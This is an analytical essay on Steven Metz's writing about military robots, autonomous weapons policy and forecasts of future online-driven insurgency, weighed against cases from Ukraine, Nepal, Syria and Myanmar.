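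That conclusion does not automatically follow either. Mines became notorious largely because they keep killing civilians for decades after a war, whereas an army can withdraw its robots or switch them off. The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have also left the treaty because of the threat from Russia, which suggests that even a well-established ban can weaken when governments feel unsafe.

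In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reviews published criticism of autonomous weapons, which goes well beyond science fiction. Critics doubt that such weapons could tell civilians from fighters, or recognise a soldier who is about to surrender. They argue that it might be unfair to hold anyone responsible if a machine committed a war crime its commander could not have foreseen. Some also hold that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines violates human dignity. To counter these critics, Horowitz cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argues that machines could commit fewer crimes than soldiers because they do not feel rage or get tired.

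The comparison with mines addresses little of this. A mine stays in one place and reacts to a simple trigger, so the person who lays it has a fair idea of what it will do. Horowitz argues that the risk grows as a machine has to do more to tell targets apart, and he cites drones that patrol in search of insurgents as an example of a much riskier use. Metz wanted the most robots and the fewest people for a similar mission.

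Metz's point about speed has a better precedent in the automatic guns that more than two dozen militaries use as a last defence for ships and bases against missiles and aircraft. Horowitz explains that an operator normally picks the targets but can switch to an automatic mode when too many arrive at once, and can still stop the gun. So armed forces do accept autonomy when people are too slow, but missiles and aircraft are a much easier case than a street with civilians in it.

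The Pentagon had also never adopted the strict rule that Metz was arguing against. Its 2012 directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not require a person to approve every shot. Sam White's *Untying the OODA Loop* (2026), an Army War College article, develops a position close to Metz's. White wants commanders to set limits before a fight, with strict confidence thresholds and automatic circuit-breakers, because algorithms can be easy to deceive and opposing systems could set off a runaway crisis. People would still make the important decisions, but earlier and with less knowledge of the particular case.

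### Operators and enemy robots

Metz thought soldiers who deploy with robots would need the same qualities soldiers have always needed. People who work with the machines remotely would not have to meet the same age and fitness standards, so the Army could recruit from a much larger pool. It might give them a separate branch with its own careers and rewards, although he thought this would make it hard to unite the two groups as one team. Remote work is also stressful, and Horowitz cites research that found similar rates of post-traumatic stress in drone pilots and pilots who fly in the cockpit.

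Metz also warned that American robots would not always be the best, because most innovation comes from private companies whose products others can buy. He added that the Army would have to protect, recover and repair its machines. He asked whether a robot might have full freedom to destroy other robots but not to attack humans, and noted that this rule would fail if robots and humans became hard to tell apart.

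It can fail sooner than that, because a robot may be carrying a person. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a ground robot that travelled about 12 kilometres each way near Pokrovsk to fetch a wounded soldier. A drone hit the robot, but the soldier survived. A weapon with permission to attack any machine could easily kill such a passenger.

### Whether robots make war easier to start

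Metz expected a future president to find it easier to send a robotic unit abroad and keep it there. This could help deter an enemy or contain a crisis. It could also tempt the president into conflicts the United States would otherwise avoid, provoke terrorism and lead to quagmires. He wrote that the founders had deliberately made it hard to use force, and that robots, "like airpower", would weaken that protection.

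P. W. Singer had already reported this worry in an excerpt from *Wired for War* (2009), in which some of the first soldiers to work with robots feared that remote war would come to seem too easy and tempting. The best evidence for it is how the United States has used drones and aircraft. It carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan, where it was unlikely to have sent troops to raid the same targets. In Libya in 2011, the Obama administration argued that it could continue operations past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit without Congress's approval, partly because no American ground troops were involved and the risk of casualties was low. Crewed aircraft also flew in that campaign, so Libya is better evidence for Metz's comparison with airpower than for an effect specific to robots.

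Other cases suggest that uncrewed weapons can also prevent escalation, because a government can lose one without losing a person. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In 2015 Turkey shot down a drone near the Syrian border with little consequence. Weeks later it shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia imposed sanctions, and a long diplomatic crisis followed.

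On this evidence, uncrewed weapons make small attacks easier to order, but there is little sign so far that they have caused large wars. Ground robots could have a bigger effect because they can hold territory. If the public loses patience because of American casualties, a robotic force might stay well beyond the three years of the "Metz threshold". A longer stay would give a sound strategy more time to work, but it would also let a president continue a failing one.

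### Inevitability and the campaign for a ban

Metz took up the wider dispute in *Crossing the Rubicon*, a column from about 2016. On one side he put Robert Work, by then deputy secretary of defense, and Shawn Brimley. The two had written in 2014 that a new kind of warfare built around uncrewed and autonomous systems had begun. They considered it inevitable because private companies were driving the technology, and concluded that the United States had to master it before its enemies did. Metz traced their reasoning to the 1990s debate on military revolutions, in which he had taken part. On the other side he put the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which he described as modelled on the campaigns against land mines and cluster munitions, and the UN Human Rights Council, which he said had called for a moratorium. The call actually came from Christof Heyns, an independent expert who reported to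 the council in 2013.

His own 2014 article had been close to Work and Brimley's position. The weak point of that position is the inference that autonomous weapons are inevitable because private companies are developing the technology. Private companies also make chemicals, yet nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons, and governments banned blinding lasers in 1995 before any army had used them widely. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce, because a change of software can switch the same robot from remote control to autonomy.

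In a second robot column for World Politics Review, Metz compared robots with the first military aircraft. Nobody could have foreseen how those aircraft would eventually affect the role of geography in war. He suggested considering what each type of robot would mean for strategy, politics and ethics. The least controversial were unarmed "helper" robots, which evacuate casualties, carry supplies, clear explosives or scout.

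### Ground robots and US rules in 2025–2026

Helper robots are now in routine use, but armed ones are still a small minority. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 100,000 missions between January and 20 August 2026, Bidochko reports, but combat made up only about 2% of the tasks in one leading brigade. Most carried supplies or casualties, which fits Metz's view that new technology first does old jobs. Armed robots have had some success under remote control. One held a position for 45 days, according to *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026). *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators used two ground robots and three aerial drones to kill a five-man Russian squad. But *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the robots in that attack. In the United States,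 the Pentagon's directive, revised in 2023, still calls for appropriate human judgement but does not require a human in the loop. President Trump told the armed forces in June 2026 to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). That same month, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Even the basic terms remain in dispute, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for the Pentagon to update its definitions.

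## Forecasts of new forms of insurgency, 2020–2026

Metz published much less after his weekly column ended in 2019. He wrote on strategic leadership for the Summer 2020 issue of *Parameters*, and in *To Deter China, Think Big* (2021) he warned that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan seemed more likely than at any time since the early Cold War. His main work was a forecast of how insurgency would change. He set it out in articles in 2021 and 2024 and, according to RSIS, is developing it into a book. In May 2025, Hutson Street Press issued a 30-page hardback called *The Future of Insurgency*, which is probably a reprint of his 1993 study.

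### Lessons from Afghanistan

In April 2021 President Biden announced that all American troops would leave Afghanistan that year, and critics said this would expose the United States to another terrorist attack. Metz replied in *How to Think About Counterinsurgency After Afghanistan* (2021), an article for Defense One. He wrote that al-Qaeda had a base in Afghanistan in 2001, but that nobody had shown it needed one to plan the September 11 attacks, or that Afghanistan suited it better than a dozen other places.

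He also thought the Afghan elite had little reason to win. Its members profited from the corruption that led some Afghans to support the Taliban, and they would lose most of their foreign aid if the Taliban disappeared. He concluded that the United States should help only governments that were willing to reform, however evil their enemies were. This would rule out many governments that ask for help, since insurgencies tend to grow where the government is corrupt or unjust.

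### Enduring nature and changing character

Military writers often distinguish the nature of war, which stays the same, from its character, which changes with technology and society. Metz applied this distinction to insurgency. By nature, it is a strategy of the weak. Insurgents exploit existing grievances, use violence mainly for its political and psychological effects, and expect the balance of power to shift towards them over time. Its character includes their aims, organisation, funding, alliances, ties to a territory and how much violence they use.

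He used the distinction to criticise counterinsurgency doctrine. In his view, armies had mistaken people's war, which suited the conditions of the mid-twentieth century, for insurgency in general, and so still treated winning popular support as their main goal. This criticism depends on which features are counted as part of insurgency's nature, however, and defenders of the older doctrine could reply that the need for popular support is one of them.

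### Three past waves

On 28 July 2021 Metz published *Not Your Grandfather's Counterinsurgency*. In this article for the Modern War Institute, he divided modern insurgency into three overlapping waves:

- The first wave ran from the 1930s to the end of the Cold War and was mainly political. Its models were Mao's movement in China and Ho Chi Minh's in Vietnam, and most rebels tried to build a rival state, as in people's war.
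- The second ran from the early 1990s to the 2010s and was more economic. Metz's examples are the Iraqi insurgency, the Taliban and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. Such groups had little foreign support and often paid for themselves through crime. Many of their fighters needed a job, and both sides had an interest in keeping the war going.
- The third began around 2011 and is more psychological. Its members want to feel powerful and fulfilled more than they want a political result. The example is the Islamic State, whose branches around Lake Chad grew as it lost ground in Iraq and Syria.

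The second and third waves closely resemble the commercial and spiritual insurgencies that Metz predicted in 1993. But some of his examples fit poorly. The Tamil Tigers had their own courts, police and small navy, so they belong in the first wave at least as much as the second. The Taliban captured Kabul 18 days after the article came out. They had taken the countryside first and then the cities, which is how Metz describes a successful first-wave insurgency.

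In *The Challenges of Next-Gen Insurgency*, published in *Parameters* three years later, Metz (2024) described trends instead of waves. Insurgents have moved from hierarchies to franchises and then to networks, and from local movements to transnational ones. They increasingly find their own money and weapons, form coalitions, innovate instead of copying others, and treat armed action as secondary. They have also become less populist and more parasitic. Metz does not define these terms, but he presumably means that insurgents once depended on people's goodwill and now live at their expense.

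Metz also describes a shift from "parallel" to "sequential" insurgency. In the parallel form, rebels such as Mao's built a new state while they destroyed the old one. Sequential insurgents, such as those in Iraq, are too weak to do both, so they attack the existing state first and leave its replacement for later. Metz shows all these trends as arrows in a figure, without dates or counts of insurgencies, so the figure illustrates his expert judgement but provides no evidence for it.

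### The Nation A scenario

Both articles imagine a future insurgency in an invented country called Nation A. In the 2024 version, it develops as follows:

1. Nation A is not very poor, and nearly everyone is online. But older people hold almost all the power, and the young cannot get the lives they believe their peers have elsewhere. Many decide that the system is corrupt beyond repair.
2. They gather in online groups, or "virtual tribes", which form around gaming, politics, popular culture or cybercrime. Most members have never met, but they come to share an ideology and a sense of purpose.
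3. Some of them begin an insurgency with a few bombings, assassinations and acts of sabotage, mostly in places where old and rich people gather. They attack remotely with commercial technology, and use parcel companies for supplies and cryptocurrency for money.
4. Groups around the world join in without orders. One attacks infrastructure and government systems, and another extorts money with ransomware and shares it with the insurgents. Others gather intelligence from public sources, or use fabricated news to make the country's leaders look incompetent or depraved.
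5. The costs build up. Security spending takes money from other services, new security measures set off huge protests, and the country's credit rating collapses. Its leaders face ridicule abroad.
6. The government gives in and creates youth councils at every level. The original insurgents accept a share of power, but groups they do not control continue the attacks, and imitators appear in other countries.

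No single attack could bring the government down. The insurgents rely on cost imposition, which means inflicting more losses than the government will accept to hold its position, even if its forces remain undefeated.

The 2021 version has the same outline but differs in some important details:

| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | About ten years ahead | 2028 |
| First insurgents | Unemployed, bored young gamers | Young people from a wider range of online groups |
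| Violence | Members gradually get better at bombing and killing | A few remote attacks, at little personal risk |
| Leaders | None described | A committee invented with deepfakes |
| Concession | Negotiations after several years | Major reforms, including youth councils |

The most important difference between Metz's 2021 and 2024 forecasts is in the violence. In 2021 he wrote that killing would hold the group together because its members could no longer abandon one another. In the 2024 forecast, the insurgents win sympathy through restraint and risk little, which makes the movement easier to join but also easier to leave. Metz has to assume that excitement and a feeling of heroism will keep people involved, and these may not last through a long campaign.

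### The part AI plays

In the 2021 version, AI is mainly a weakness of the state. Nation A depends on AI-run technology, so the insurgents sabotage it, and foreign hackers attack the control systems. A small group can cause much more disruption this way than by attacking buildings.

Metz also expected governments to use AI to analyse intelligence, which would make a rebel headquarters or chain of command easier to find. Insurgents would therefore spread out into networks with few central points to attack. But the Nation A insurgents would still leave traces in chat logs, parcel records and cryptocurrency payments. AI is well suited to searching such data in bulk, so moving online could expose them more than it protects them.

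Metz's third use for AI is deception. In 2024 the insurgents use deepfakes to create charismatic leaders whom the security forces can never arrest or kill. This reverses Metz and Kievit's fictional Cuban operation, where American officials invented the rebel leader. The earlier story also suggests that the government could respond with its own videos of the invented leaders surrendering or denouncing each other, since nobody has ever met them. The insurgents would then need a reliable way to prove which videos were theirs, such as a digital signature, and their followers would have to check it.

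AI does not carry out attacks by itself in either version. The insurgents need foreign hackers because they lack hacking skills. A capable AI model might supply those skills, which would allow a small group to do much of this damage without the support of a worldwide movement.

### How likely is it?

In 2021 Metz called the scenario plausible, and in 2024 he called it feasible, but he did not claim that events would follow it exactly. A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is, because it comes true only if every step happens. If each of the six steps above had a 70% chance once the previous one had occurred, the whole sequence would have only about a 12% chance.

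Some steps have precedents. In 2022 hundreds of thousands of people followed an online channel that the Ukrainian government had set up to organise volunteer cyberattacks on Russia, which shows that outsiders will join a distant cause. It is much less clear that such attacks force concessions. Russia did not change its policy. The same year, a ransomware gang crippled many Costa Rican government systems and called for the government's overthrow, but the president declared an emergency and refused to pay.

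Metz is less convincing when he calls the Maoist model of building a rival state obsolete. In December 2024, little more than three months after his article appeared, the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which had governed much of Idlib province for years, overthrew Syria's government in a fast ground offensive. In Congo, the M23 rebels took the city of Goma in January 2025, and a photograph in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Insurgency-Related Conflict* (2026) shows them at the reopening of a bank there that April. Neither group is Maoist, but both held territory and governed it. Metz could answer that Syria's government was unusually weak, since he accepts that an insurgency has a better chance against a flawed state that has lost its foreign backers.

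Myanmar is probably the best example of a mixture of old and new forms of insurgency. After the army seized power in 2021 and shot protesters, many young people took up arms. They raised money online, partly through a mobile game, and attacked with commercial drones. But they also trained in the jungle with older ethnic armies, captured territory and set up local administrations.

Research on past insurgencies points to more gradual change. RAND's *The Future of Insurgency* (2013), a journal article with the same title as Metz's 1993 study, used quantitative and qualitative data to examine causes, outside support, strategies and tactics. Like Metz, it predicted that insurgents would use commercial technology for propaganda and recruitment, and encryption to hide. But it also predicted that they would keep attacking mechanised forces with homemade bombs, which they would learn to make faster.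 It suggested that China might become more involved in supporting insurgencies, whereas Metz describes a trend towards insurgents who fund and arm themselves.

Other scholars also think insurgency is changing. According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, David Ucko's book *The Insurgent's Dilemma* is about how rebels can challenge a state violently without provoking a devastating response. Nation A's hidden, remote insurgents are one possible solution to that problem. But Alec Worsnop's research, described in the University of Maryland's *Fight Smarter, Not Bigger*, finds that leadership matters more to insurgents' success than firepower. A deepfake can inspire followers but cannot train or discipline them. Metz wrote that loose networks are hard to destroy but struggle to gather enough power to replace a state, which may be why the insurgents he imagines settle for a share of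 power.

The forecast also contradicts itself. Metz says that future insurgents will not compete for "hearts and minds", yet his insurgents succeed partly because influencers praise them, sympathisers see their cause as just, and the public protests against the government's security measures. They do compete for support, but from a worldwide audience instead of villagers. If so, a government's best defence might still be the fairly traditional one of treating young people better before the insurgency starts.

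### The youth uprisings of 2025

In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people protested, already angry about corruption and the wealth of politicians' families, and police killed 19 people on the first day. The next day crowds burned the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned. Activists used Discord, a chat platform, to debate who should lead an interim government, and the former chief justice they favoured took office that week. In October, after weeks of youth protests in Madagascar, an army unit joined the protesters and seized power.

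Metz made his forecast before these events and did not draw the comparison himself. These events match the first two steps of the Nation A scenario well, because young people resented an older elite and organised online, partly through a gaming platform. Imitation across borders also fits, since protesters in several countries flew the same pirate flag from a Japanese cartoon.

The later steps do not match what happened in Nepal, where protesters went out in person at great risk, crowds did most of the damage, and the government fell within two days. Foreign hackers and ransomware did not decide the outcome. Metz excludes nonviolent movements from insurgency and calls them at most "proto- or semi-insurgencies", because he thinks a definition that did not require violence would be too broad to be useful. Nepal's uprising was violent, but it falls outside his definition because no organisation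 carried on a long campaign.

The uprisings are therefore good evidence that anger between generations can bring down a government, but not that it will lead to insurgency. They may even count against the forecast, because Metz considers insurgency a strategy of desperation, and people who can force out a government in two days do not need it. His scenario is more plausible in countries where the state survives the protests and leaves young people with no other way to gain power, as in Myanmar.

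### A forecasting body, and an Army with other priorities

Metz's main recommendation in the 2021 article was a new organisation to study future insurgency through research, wargames and experiments, and to monitor how real insurgents adapt. Other agencies would turn its ideas into practical capabilities. He wanted the organisation outside the Defense Department because much of the conflict would not be military, and suggested putting it in the National Security Council, which advises the president. Ucko likewise considers the American approach too militaristic, according to the Modern War Institute's *David Ucko, The Insurgent’s Dilemma*.

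Metz modeled his proposal on the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small office that made long-range comparisons of the United States and its rivals. Such an office can be vulnerable. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it. Two months later the Trump administration also made large cuts to the National Security Council's staff. Monitoring would probably be the most valuable part of Metz's proposal, because it could show whether actual insurgencies follow the trends he forecast.

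Richard Hooker, a retired Army colonel, has almost the opposite worry about the Army. In *The State of the US Army* (2026), he argues that it is still dangerously organised for counterinsurgency and could struggle in a ground war with Russia or China. Only 11 of its 31 active combat brigades are heavy. It has too little artillery and electronic warfare equipment, is far behind in drones, and lost its divisions' short-range air defence battalions after 2001. Hooker wants to cut special operations forces to their size before the September 11 attacks, and questions the need for separate brigades that train and advise foreign armies.

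Counterinsurgency did not cause all of this. By Hooker's own figures, the artillery shrank from 218 battalions to 141 by 1999, before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Tripodi and Wiger wrote in *Worthless COIN?* (2022) that the Army had already lost interest in counterinsurgency training, and Beaver reports in *U.S. Army* (2026) that it is getting rid of surplus vehicles suited to such wars. These accounts and Hooker's can all be right, because an army can stop training for one kind of war long before it replaces the units it built to fight it.

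Hooker does not discuss Metz, and they disagree less than it seems. Both think the Army is too attached to the past, although Hooker means the wars since 2001 and Metz means a doctrine based on Mao's model. Soldiers would also have a smaller role in countering the future insurgency Metz describes, since Nation A would mainly need cyber defence, police work and political reform. The United States could build the heavier Army Hooker wants and still set up Metz's forecasting body at little cost.

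Traditional counterinsurgency would lose support under both proposals, but it still has defenders. In the same issue of *Parameters* as Hooker's article, Gareth Prendergast and John Nagl present the Irish National Army's campaign of 1922–23 as a model, according to *From the Editor in Chief* (2026). Metz would probably call this backward-looking. But groups like M23 still capture cities and govern them, and a government facing one may have more need of the advisers Hooker would cut than of a plan for Nation A.
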